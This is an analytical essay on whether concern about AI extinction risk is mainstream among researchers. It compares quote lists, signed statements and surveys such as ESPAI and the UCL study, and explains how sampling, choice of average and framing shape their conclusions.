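# Is Worry About AI Risk Mainstream Among Experts? What Quotes, Signed Statements and Surveys Can Show

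## The question and the two kinds of evidence

Some of the people who study and build artificial intelligence (AI) think that future systems could cause human extinction, or a loss of human power about as bad and as lasting. People disagree about how many hold this view. Some say the worry belongs to a fringe of activists and a few famous names, while others say it is common inside the field. This dispute is about what people believe, so one can settle it, at least roughly, without settling whether the worried people are right. The two kinds of evidence are lists of named people who have voiced the worry and surveys of researchers.

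Both kinds of evidence were in the news in the autumn of 2026. In September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within days, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) listed nine researchers and executives who had spoken out, including Coxon, and *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers 2026) reported that senior figures stood behind the warning. Two months later Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, took a new survey of researchers as a sign that unease was "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners". Yet Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from a 2024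 survey of researchers by a team at University College London (UCL), writing that most of them "were not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios".

The number of worried experts matters to outsiders because most of them cannot check the technical arguments. If everyone who worked on AI were calm about it, that would be a good reason for the rest of us to be calm. Katja Grace, who leads a series of surveys at the research group AI Impacts, grants this in the group's *FAQ* on the surveys' methods. She adds that people have often assumed or stated that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, meaning extinction or something equally final.

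Scott Alexander's blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (Slate Star Codex, May 2015) describes how this reassurance changed. Around 2007, people who raised the risk were usually told to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. Then Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk said they were concerned, and the reply became that a few academics and businesspeople might believe it, "but never real experts in the field". Journalists cited experts to support this reply. Popular Science told its readers that genuine AI researchers "are not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them". *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI* (Polhemus, 2015) recounts that the writer Ramez Naam set aside the celebrities because they lacked expertise and turned to only four researchers, Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, and three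 of his peers. Littman called the dire predictions "simply not realistic".

The AI researcher Oren Etzioni tried to do better in 2016 with a survey, which he wrote up under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 answers about when superintelligence (machines far more capable than people) would arrive, of which 67.5% were "more than 25 years" and 25% were "never". But someone who expects superintelligence to be decades away can still worry about it. Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, had answered "more than 25 years" himself, and he then wrote a reply with Allan Dafoe, MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. According to FHI, the Oxford institute where Dafoe was a research associate, the two objected to the survey's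 design and to Etzioni's reading of the results. Etzioni apologized in response.

### Katja Grace's argument

By 2017 the common impression had reversed, and people were saying that worry about AI had become mainstream among researchers. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, pointed out that this impression was no easier to check than the old one. She wrote that it is hard to tell "a loud minority" from "the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg" by voiced opinion alone.

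A quote collection is a list of statements, chosen by a compiler, from named and usually prominent people. According to Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, a good one can show that worry about AI is "no longer a fringe view", because many big names hold it. She could not tell from quotes how opinion is distributed. For that she would have needed to know how many names there are in total, how big they are, and what "publication biases" affect which of their views reach the reader.

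The most obvious of these gaps is the missing total number of researchers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) identified 165,226 different people to survey who had published AI papers over a little more than four years. Zeteo's nine would be about one in 18,000 of that group. The list would look the same if those nine were the only worried people in the field or if nearly all their colleagues agreed with them. It can therefore refute the claim that nobody is worried, but not the claim that hardly anybody is.

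Stature is hard to define. Hawking, Gates and Musk are very famous, but Naam complained that none of them worked on AI. Alexander responded by listing only highly regarded researchers. A reader would still want to know how many other researchers of the same rank there are and what they think.

The obvious bias in what gets published is towards alarm. One person in the UCL survey, asked for their greatest worry about AI, replied "Nothing, it's just a software", which compilers and newspapers are unlikely to quote. But other pressures can lead experts to understate their concern in public. Alexander's post quotes Russell as finding that senior colleagues who had never shown concern in public were privately taking the issue seriously. According to the page that carries the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, the statement exists because people find it difficult to voice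 concern about the most severe risks. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their words for the press. So a reader cannot simply discount a quote collection for sensationalism, because we don't know whether it overstates or understates experts' concern.

Some of the people in these collections make claims about how common the fear is. Anna Wang of Anthropic, one of Zeteo's nine, called it "a common sentiment amongst my peers". She is in a position to know what her colleagues say, but they aren't a random sample of the field.

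Instead of waiting for people to speak, Grace wrote to them. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) credits the work to her and John Salvatier, with Dafoe and two other collaborators. The survey's long-run questions were about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A chart that Grace published in June 2017 shows how 355 machine learning researchers each divided 100% among possible outcomes of HLMI for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Each researcher got one column, so an unworried researcher took up as much space as a worried one.

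She was frank about the hole in it. Nearly four times as many researchers had not answered, and of their views she wrote "we don't know". The counts that Slate Star Codex gave that month bear her out: 1,634 people contacted and 352 responses (three fewer than in Grace's chart), which leaves 1,282 silent, or 3.6 for every one who replied. (Alexander also disclosed there that Grace was his girlfriend, which is worth knowing when the compiler of the best-known list praises the survey.)

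Grace tried to keep people's views about extinction from affecting who took the survey. As she remembered it, the invitation offered money and mentioned "progress in the field", and people came to the subject of extinction only after they had started. Three quarters of those who agreed to take the survey reached the question in the chart. She guessed that the answers came from "a reasonable slice" of the machine learning researchers who publish in good venues. Her precaution does less about people with no interest in where the field is heading, who might well delete the invitation and might also hold different views about the risk. Still, a survey is a real improvement over a list, because the people running it can at least count those who didn't respond.

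She also warned readers of the chart that a researcher who expects an extremely bad outcome may not want more safety research, because they may think the situation is hopeless.

### What the terms mean

An extinction-level outcome is what Grace's later surveys call "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", caused by AI. Claims Journal's *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026) includes a scenario, described by researchers, in which an AI designs an unstoppable disease. The second half of the definition covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. Grace included these because she wanted to capture anything that is effectively the end of humanity. She admits that, as a result, nobody can tell how much of a respondent's answer refers to literal extinction.

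Misinformation and job loss differ from extinction because humanity could suffer badly from either and still recover. One UCL respondent feared fake videos that sway elections, and another feared that AI would replace white-collar jobs entirely. A researcher may worry a great deal about these risks and give extinction no thought, or worry about both, so "AI researchers are worried" means little unless we know which risks they are worried about.

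The population is the whole group that a claim describes. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, October 2026) reports a poll in which 64% held that opinion. The poll's population is American adults, so the figure is not evidence about AI researchers.

A sampling frame is the list from which a survey's invitees are drawn. Good lists exist for "Americans", but the UCL team found no ready-made list of "AI researchers", so they built one from people who had written papers in four computing categories of an online repository. That frame leaves out an engineer who trains large models at a company and never publishes, though most people would count them as an AI researcher, and it includes a social scientist who posted one paper about the effects of AI.

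The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. In the 2016 survey it was 352 out of 1,634, or about 22%. The rate depends on what counts as an answer, because some people start a questionnaire but don't finish it.

The median and the mean are two ways to summarize many answers in one number. Suppose five researchers put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum divided by five, 15.2%. If the most worried researcher goes from 50% to 100%, the mean rises to 25.2% but the median stays at 5%. Real answers are skewed in the same way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for one question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, so two accurate headlines about that question could give numbers that differ threefold.

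The same paper illustrates why the population matters even more than the choice of average. It reports a survey that put a close variant of that question to people at a public event at Harvard. Before the event began, their mean answer was already 50.5%. The wording differed a little, the answers came in bands, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys. But the audience was also self-selected, so its answers are very weak evidence of what researchers think.

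A percentage for the risk of extinction by AI is one person's opinion of how likely it is, because it cannot be calculated from past records the way the chance of dying by lightning can. It is popularly called p(doom), and Scribner (2026) discussed the growing interest in it in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published the day after Coxon's resignation. That same week, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of the field, called 10% a reasonable estimate for human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put it above 10% within the next decade. People can also be worried without having a number. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know his probability of literal extinction, but called the current pace "frankly terrifying."

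Researchers disagree about whether to ask for such numbers at all. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the practice treats respondents as if they had privileged access to the future, and that it "sheds very little light on diversity or uncertainty" among them. Grace has never claimed that the figures are very reliable forecasts. In 2017 she conceded that a 5% answer might turn out to be "misuse of small probabilities or something". She argues in the later AI Impacts document that even rough guesses show whether people in the field are as confident of safety as outsiders had supposed. That seems good enough for a head count, since a percentage can fairly record what the respondent believes even if it is worthless as a prediction.

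### The main evidence

Alexander's 2015 post collects quotes from leading AI researchers. Krakovna (2015) soon relayed it, in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, to readers of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on large-scale risks from technology. Signed statements are fixed texts that people endorse by name. The Center for AI Safety collected signatures for a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

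Grace's series is called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among people who had published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. The UCL survey of summer 2024 had more than 4,000 respondents from a broader range of authors. Its central question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

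## What "a mainstream concern" can mean

Someone who calls extinction by AI a mainstream concern among experts could be making any of five claims. People often cite evidence for one of these claims in a dispute about another.

In its weakest sense, calling a concern "mainstream" means that some respected experts share it. A few names can show this, as long as the people are respected experts and meant what they wrote. The nine people on Zeteo's list would be enough.

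Prevalence is the share of the field that thinks an extinction-level outcome is likely enough to take seriously. Measuring it requires surveying a sample of the whole field, including people who never speak about the subject in public. It also requires deciding how large a chance counts, and any cut-off, such as ten percent, is arbitrary.

Priority is the share of people who name a risk as their greatest worry. Each person can name only one, so if a field has fifty things to worry about, most of them will get a small share however seriously people take them.

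Consensus means that nearly everyone agrees, say nine in ten. Only a survey can establish a consensus, though a list of eminent dissenters is enough to refute one. For example, a dozen eminent researchers who think AI could kill everyone show that the field does not agree that AI is safe, and a dozen eminent sceptics would refute a consensus that it is unsafe.

A large share of experts may also want action. Finding out requires asking them about particular measures, because a researcher can want more money for safety research and still oppose any slowdown.

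### What ESPAI respondents answered in 2023

Grace and colleagues used four questions to ask about extinction-level outcomes, and nearly every respondent answered two of them. For the general question, they asked everyone to divide 100% among possible long-run effects of HLMI, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They then asked each respondent one of three more direct questions, chosen at random.

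| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effects of HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Future AI advances causing an extinction-level outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing an extinction-level outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

On the general question, 38% of respondents gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance. On the three direct questions, the share ranged from 41% to 51%. These figures are the source of the widely repeated statement that 38% to 51% of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk of something as bad as extinction.

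The 51% must come from the question about control. A median of 5% means that at least half the respondents answered 5% or less, so no more than half can have answered 10% or more, and only the control question had a higher median. Anyone who writes that "half of AI researchers" gave a 10% chance is relying on one question out of four. (It is also a narrower question than the one about AI advances in general, so its answers ought to be lower. That they were higher is an effect of wording.)

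The choice of cut-off matters even more. On the general question, 57.8% of respondents put the chance of the worst outcomes at 5% or more, 38% put it at 10% or more, and about one in ten put it at 25% or more. So "most researchers", "over a third of researchers" and "one researcher in ten" are all accurate reports of the same answers. All three shares are far too large for a fringe view.

It is also far too low for a consensus, since 42% of respondents gave the worst outcomes less than a 5% chance. Many respondents were both hopeful and worried. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists still gave the worst outcomes at least 5%. That group makes up about a third of all respondents and more than half of everyone who gave the worst outcomes at least 5%, so the typical "worried" researcher in this survey expects AI to turn out well. Among the pessimists,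 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least 5%. Grace and colleagues infer from this spread of answers that there is no strong evidence, or none that all experts understand, that would make such a catastrophe either certain or implausible.

A different survey comes closer to a consensus. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". But that statement is easy to accept. Experts can agree with it and still think a catastrophe is very unlikely, just as a bridge engineer should be concerned about collapse even when it is very unlikely. A catastrophe can also be much less severe than extinction.

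The ESPAI respondents were also asked what they wanted done, and they agreed more about safety research than about the pace of progress. Seventy percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and AI Impacts adds that a third wanted "much more" of it. The question's definition of safety research included making algorithms easier to interpret and policy research on spreading AI's benefits, with long-term existential risk as one example among several, so the result doesn't measure concern about extinction specifically. No option had a majority on the pace of progress. About 35% would have felt most optimistic with slower progress over the next five years, 27% with the current speed and 38% with faster progress.

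Grace and colleagues also asked respondents about Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable AI system will carry out a request literally, even when the result isn't what the person wanted. This is a version of the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue what people intend. A small majority (54%) called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Yet respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI, so they distinguished how serious a problem is from whether it should come first.

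### What the UCL respondents answered in 2024

O'Donovan and colleagues measured priority directly by asking people for the one thing that most worried them about AI. They received 3,718 answers and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, or codes. The most common codes are listed here, along with those closest to an extinction-level outcome. The number of answers for each code is calculated from the percentages.

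| Code | Share of answers | Answers (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | 394 |
| Misuse | 9.9% | 368 |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | 327 |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | 264 |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | 149 |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | 126 |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | 74 |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | 37 |

The survey's headline, "only 3% of AI researchers prioritise existential risks", comes from the 3.4% for existential risk. A reader might object that three other categories describe much the same fear, and that the four add up to 10.4%, almost as much as malicious use, the top category.

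That sum may count some answers more than once, because each answer could carry up to three codes. Somebody who wrote that they feared losing control of a superintelligence that then wipes us out could appear in three of these rows. Across the whole survey, the published rows add up to about 137%, so the average answer had roughly 1.4 codes. The rows for malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8%, but O’Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of them.

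The share of answers with at least one of the four codes near extinction is therefore between 4.0%, if everyone in the three smaller rows is also in the alignment row, and 10.4%, if nobody is in two rows. Some of those answers hardly belong there. The sample answer for "advanced AI" is "I think the most interesting one is AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work), which may not be a fear of anything. But a person who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a plague would presumably be counted under malicious use instead. The codes mostly sort worries by cause rather than by the size of the outcome, so no sum of rows gives the exact share of answers that express fear of an extinction-level outcome.

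Even at 10.4%, about nine in ten respondents named something else. As a finding about priority this is solid enough.

Many people can care about a risk that gets only a small share here, because this question allows only one answer. Misinformation got 8.8%. In ESPAI, where respondents could express concern about each of eleven scenarios, 86% of those who rated the list said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a share about ten times as large. For extinction-level outcomes, the share falls from between 38% and 51% in ESPAI to 3.4% here, a factor of 11 to 15. The comparison is rough because the two ESPAI questions measure different things, but the drop for extinction is not drastically larger than the drop for misinformation.

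### How both results can be true

Suppose that 45 out of 100 researchers give an extinction-level outcome at least a 10% chance, and that three of those 45 worry about it more than anything else about AI. The other 97 researchers worry most about fake videos, lost jobs or criminals. Grace's question would give 45% for this group and the UCL question would give 3%, without any researcher contradicting themselves.

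We can use the real figures to work out how many people must be in the position of those 42. In the most generous case, everyone with one of the four codes near extinction would also have given it at least a 10% chance, and no answer had two of the codes. Then 10.4% of the population put such a risk first. The lowest ESPAI figure for people who see at least a 10% chance is 38%, so nearly three quarters of them would still have some other greatest worry. If only the existential-risk code counts, that share rises to over nine in ten.

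Someone who weighs a worry by multiplying the chance of a loss by its size would put a 10% chance of extinction above everything else in the table. Evidently most of these researchers don't weigh their worries that way or don't quite believe their own percentages, and probably both are partly true. People tend to worry about what is already happening, as fake videos and automated scams were by the summer of 2024.

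Ordinary people do the same. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, whose top concern is losing his job to self-driving trucks. Theusch also brought up the film *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said he didn't know where it was going to land. A poll that asked only for his greatest worry would record job loss but not the *Terminator* scenario.

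The two results can both hold in one population, but this doesn't show that they do. Grace's team invited people who had published at six leading AI venues in October 2023, and the UCL team invited a much broader group the following summer. Those differences may explain some of the gap. Most of the people invited to each survey did not answer. But the pattern also appears within ESPAI, where the same pool of respondents gave extinction a substantial chance and were most widely concerned about misinformation and the manipulation of public opinion (79%). In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace remarks that AI researchers commonly seem to express more concern about issues other than extinction. She rightly doesn't treat this as a problem for her results.

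### What each team concludes

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", a phrase from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They mean that researchers worry about how people deploy AI and what harm follows, not about a potential superintelligence. They present the 3% as a corrective to the attention that long-term risks get in the field of AI safety.

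Their data support the part of this about priority, but seem to give much weaker support for inferring what researchers think AI *is* from what worries them most. In the same survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. The team didn't define AGI, so respondents may have had different things in mind, but people who expect machines with general intelligence don't obviously regard AI as one more technology. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Even 5% is a small share, which suggests that people can expect very powerful AI and still worry most about something more immediate.

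Another UCL result, which looks like better evidence of calm, doesn't show how bad respondents think the bad outcomes could be. In the UCL survey, 87% of the researchers thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and only 9% thought that the risks are greater. But the optimists in ESPAI had a similar view of the balance, and nearly half of them gave the worst outcomes at least a 5% chance.

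The team then recommends that policymakers and researchers work on harms that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". A ranking of worries can't support that recommendation, because people who rank misinformation first may still want work done on the concerns they rank lower.

Karanam, who did most of the coding, writes more cautiously that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because the share was about the same in universities and in industry and because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI. She takes this as a sign that the language of existential risk has moved from a niche ideology to a "more mainstream" way of thinking about AI. She also denies that researchers are preoccupied with extinction. The two views are consistent, because a concern can be widespread among researchers without being their priority.

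Grace's conclusion is narrower than many of the headlines about her survey. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she argues that researchers' uncertainty shows "the default assumption in confident safety was mistaken". This requires only that the field has no consensus that AI is safe and that doubters are too common to dismiss as a few eccentrics. Her figures easily support both points, and her conclusion would hold even if the true share of doubters were 20%. The figures don't show that researchers are confident that AI is dangerous, or that they would rank extinction as their top concern.

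Some of her critics object on exactly that last point. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, who took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. He called its questions about extinction "baseless speculation" and said that such notions serve as a smokescreen for "mundane but much more urgent issues". Grace answered that it is important to know whether most of the researchers surveyed believe existential risk is a concern, though not to the exclusion of all else. Van Erven's complaint about urgency is a complaint about priority, and her answer is about prevalence. (His other complaint, that the questions name no mechanism, is about what the answers mean.)

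### Mainstream among whom?

Each of the five claims must also specify whose views it describes. A useful third survey covers AI researchers who publish. Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025), in *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts*, grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how they rated both the risks and the benefits of AI, and compared them with a sample of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues, who consider the survey more robust than ESPAI, report that the largest group of scientists, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Bao and her co-authors call this view ambivalence. Another 9.5% of scientists were sceptical, seeing high risks and low benefits, compared with 25.3% of the public.

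In total, about 50% of the scientists and 47% of the public saw high risks. The two groups differ mainly in that most of the scientists who saw high risks also saw high benefits. The risks were social ones, such as lost jobs and worse inequality, so the study doesn't show how common worry about extinction is. But it is consistent with the ESPAI survey, in which some respondents were both hopeful and alarmed, and it suggests that seeing great benefits should not be treated as the opposite of being worried.

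The views of employees at the leading AI companies are harder to measure. ESPAI and the UCL survey both reached people in industry, but "industry" covers far more than the few companies that build the most advanced systems. The 1,171 employee signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* show that many people inside those companies want some action, but not what share of staff do.

Pollsters have surveyed proper samples of the American public. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation, conducted the October 2026 poll in which 64% of adults said AI is developing too fast. It interviewed 2,140 adults in late September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) held this view. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds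 of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar figure of 63% for February, with only 2% saying "too slowly".

So unease about the pace of AI is mainstream among Americans by any standard. But people may think AI is moving too fast because of schools, electricity bills or their own jobs, rather than because they fear extinction. On the AP-NORC question that comes closest to extinction, about eight in ten adults said it is extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. That is close to a consensus for action, but respondents could call any number of goals important, and Fortune reports that about as many wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers.

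The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* reports that when voters had to choose which worried them more, AI disrupting the economy or AI falling out of human control, they leaned towards the economy.

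## What lists of names can show: quote collections and signed statements

In May 2015 Scott Alexander published "AI Researchers on AI Risk" to prove the weakest of the five claims, that some respected experts share the concern. He called the post a "counter-list" to the articles that quoted only researchers who dismissed the risk.

### The 2015 list

Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that he wanted to list full professors at good universities with many highly cited papers, or very well-respected scientists at big companies. They had to work in AI and machine learning, and to have spoken strongly, more than once, about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". (The singularity is a hoped-for or feared moment when machines start to design better versions of themselves and leave human intelligence far behind.) The "and/or" means the list can include a researcher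 who expects superintelligent machines soon but isn't afraid of them.

The list named twelve people. Ten were alive: Stuart Russell, David McAllester, Hans Moravec, Shane Legg, Steve Omohundro, Murray Shanahan, Marcus Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Richard Sutton and Andrew Davison. The other two were Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good. Their credentials were strong. Sutton, for example, co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, and Legg co-founded DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before.

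The quotations are more uneven. Russell wrote of "species-ending problems", McAllester of an "incredibly dangerous scenario", and Sutton told a conference that future AIs "will not be under our control". But Moravec welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's heirs, and Alexander's main evidence for both Moravec's and Shanahan's views was Amazon's description of a book. Schmidhuber said that Russell's concerns "seem reasonable". Davison declined to say much, except that he was not "in the super-optimistic camp". Of the ten living researchers, only Russell mentions the possible end of the species in his own quoted words. So the list is strong evidence that eminent researchers took superintelligence seriously in 2015, but fairly weak evidence that they feared extinction.

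Alexander worried that readers would imagine two hostile camps, so he also quoted the sceptics. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI lab and was probably the most vocal sceptic, had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it". Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the subject of headlines such as "Nothing To Fear From Artificial Intelligence", had told an interviewer that even a small chance made it "worth investing time and effort to be proactive". Alexander concluded that sceptics and believers wanted nearly the same thing, a few bright people working on the problem without panic or a ban on research, but differed over when to start.

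He thanked people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) for their help. Both organisations work on AI risk, so their help probably made worried researchers easier for him to find, though it is no reason to doubt the quotes.

Krakovna soon summarised the post for FLI's readers, writing that "AI researchers agree that hype is bad and research into potential risks is good". That may well have been true, but the post listed a dozen believers and a couple of sceptics, and such a list can't show what AI researchers in general think. When Alexander himself wanted to say what most researchers expected, he cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, and he warned that people who took human-level AI seriously might have been more likely to answer it.

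### From names to a share

Spelled out, the argument from a list to a claim about experts in general goes like this:

1. The people on the list are experts on the question.
2. They said the quoted words and meant them.
3. The words express worry about an extinction-level outcome.
4. So at least that many experts are worried.
5. The people on the list make up a large part of all the experts of their rank.
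6. So worry is common among experts of that rank.

A patient reader can check the first three premises, and the fourth line follows from them. One solid case refutes the claim that "nobody serious worries about this", and Russell was already one in 2015. Nearly every list fails at the fifth line, because the compiler never counted the people of equal rank who are not on it. Katja Grace made this complaint about quotes in 2017, and simple arithmetic shows how much the missing count weakens the argument.

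Suppose somebody collects quotes from 20 eminent researchers who fear an extinction-level outcome. The list would be the same whether the field had 500 equally prominent people, in which case the 20 would be 4% of them, or only 60, in which case they would be a third.

Both figures are minimums, since some of the people who said nothing may be worried too. If another compiler finds 15 equally prominent researchers who dismiss the risk, the worried share is between 4% and 97% in a group of 500 such researchers, and between 33% and 75% in a group of 60. In general, with *k* worried names, *s* unworried names and *N* people in all, the worried share is between *k*/*N* and 1 − *s*/*N*. Adding a few more names barely narrows that range unless *N* is small.

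A compiler who wanted to report what share of a group is worried could define the group first. For example, they could look up every living winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and report how many are worried, how many are not, and how many have never said. The result would describe only prize-winners. Alexander's criteria don't allow this method, because nobody has a register of "good schools" or "good track records".

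Anyone can use the same method to make a list of sceptics. The articles Alexander was answering had named LeCun and Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before moving to Baidu. Both easily meet Alexander's standard for prestige. A list of such people refutes the claim that every serious researcher is worried, but like his list, it can't show how common its view is, because the people on it were chosen for holding that view.

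Some people could appear on either list, depending on which of their statements the compiler quotes. LeCun said that the singularity was "so far out that we can write science fiction about it", but he also said that the field needed precautionary measures and guidelines. Horvitz doubted that a virtual receptionist could ever lead to something that takes over the world, but he also thought the stakes were high enough to justify work on unlikely scenarios.

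### Filters between belief and quotation

Comparing the numbers of worried and unworried experts quoted in the press can make up for the missing number only if both groups are equally likely to be quoted. If they aren't, three quarters of the researchers quoted in newspapers could be worried even though the share among all researchers is different.

Suppose a round-up quotes 15 worried researchers and 5 unworried ones, a ratio of three to one. If a worried researcher is six times as likely as an unworried one to be quoted, the true ratio in the field is one to two, so only a third are worried. If a worried researcher is half as likely to be quoted, the true ratio is six to one, and 86% are worried. These numbers are also invented, but in general the true ratio is the quoted ratio divided by how many times as likely a worried researcher is to be quoted as an unworried one. Nobody has measured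 that relative likelihood, but one can look at the pressures that affect it and ask whether each raises or lowers it.

A compiler's choice of whom to quote skews the collection towards what the compiler set out to show. This made experts seem more worried in Alexander's list and less worried in the articles he was answering.

Press interest in alarm mostly pushes up. The posts that Zeteo reproduced in September 2026 came with their view counts. Evan Hubinger's post, with his figure of more than 10%, had 40.2 million views. Jason Wolfe's more hedged reply to it had 506,000, about an eightieth as many. Wolfe posted later and further down the conversation, so the hedged wording can't account for the whole difference. Still, a journalist who looked for what people were reading would have found Hubinger first. (The press does not always prefer alarm. In 2015 the better story was that real experts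 thought Elon Musk was being silly.)

Employers can both discourage and encourage warnings about AI. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story, describes video testimonials that the nonprofit Palisade Research collected from people at AI companies. They said the labs celebrated employees who built new models more than those who urged caution. An employee at such a company has a reason to keep quiet. But many outsiders suspect that the companies advertise the danger because it makes their products sound powerful, and several of the people who spoke out in September denied this. The same story reports that Anthropic planned to warn investors in its share offering about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have legal reasons to tell investors about anything that could go wrong, so that warning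 is weak evidence of what anyone at Anthropic believes.

Lists of names leave out some worried experts who fear for their careers, and that fear was probably strongest when the worry was unfashionable. Davison introduced his views on superhuman AI with the words "At the risk of going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles". McAllester wrote that most academics in computer science dismissed any talk of real success in AI. People in industry have less to lose by speaking once they leave. Jacob Coxon posted his warning on the day he resigned from Anthropic, and Alex Turner, another of Zeteo's nine, had left Google DeepMind in June. Because many current employees stay quiet, former employees are easier to quote, but those who left over a risk are presumably more worried than the colleagues who stayed, and so less typical.

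Compilers who are worried about AI usually make vague statements sound more alarming than they were. Zeteo put Wolfe among nine experts "warning it could kill us all very soon", although he had said only that AI could go badly in a number of ways and that humanity would be lucky to avoid them all. Chivers put "human extinction warning" in a headline over a story about Paul Christiano, an influential safety researcher, whose quote was about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". The headline was not far wrong, because irreversible loss of control is an extinction-level outcome in the broad sense, but someone can expect humans to lose control without expecting them to die. Headline writers erred in the other direction with Horvitz, summarizing his mixed feelings as "Nothing To Fear".

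My guess about how these pressures balance would be worth little, as would anyone else's, but they seem to have shifted over time. A professor who feared superintelligence had good reasons to say nothing in 2015, while an AI researcher who voiced that fear in the second week of September 2026 could reach tens of millions of people within hours.

### The warnings of September 2026

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In his resignation thread, he accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence. He argued that Anthropic was trying to build it first because the company believed it was the only responsible lab (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*).

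The episode was unusual because people who still worked at the companies agreed with Coxon in public. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and added his figure of more than 10%. Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic, said he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of surviving, and expected that "a great many" colleagues across the industry would too. Turner wrote that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Later that month, Neel Nanda of DeepMind said in one of Palisade's videos that the chance of extinction was at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high".

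This is much better evidence for the first four lines of the argument than the 2015 list. Hubinger and Nanda work on the problem, spoke for themselves under their own names, and gave numbers, so readers don't have to interpret their words or rely on a publisher's blurb.

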